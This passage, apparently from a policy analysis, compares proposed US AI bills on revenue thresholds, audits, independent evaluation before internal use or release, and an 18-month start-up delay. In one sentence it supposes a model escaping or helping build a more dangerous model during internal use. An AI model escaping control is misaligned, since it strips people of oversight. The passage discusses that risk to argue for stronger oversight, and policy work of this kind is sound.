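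The FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills before Congress, would base obligations on what an AI system can do. The July version also had an economic test. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X. A company with a powerful prototype and few customers, the kind Yudkowsky worries about, would face only annual audits.

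It also matters whether a rule covers unreleased models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would be too late if a model escaped, or helped to build a more dangerous one, while the company was still using it internally. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers asked for independent examination of models before internal use as well as before release. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research also applies before release, but the wait is voluntary and the company can abandon it.

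The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to what the letter asked for. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If a government waited for the capability rule's warning before starting such preparations, those 18 months would use up all the available time in the last example and leave only six months in the first and third.
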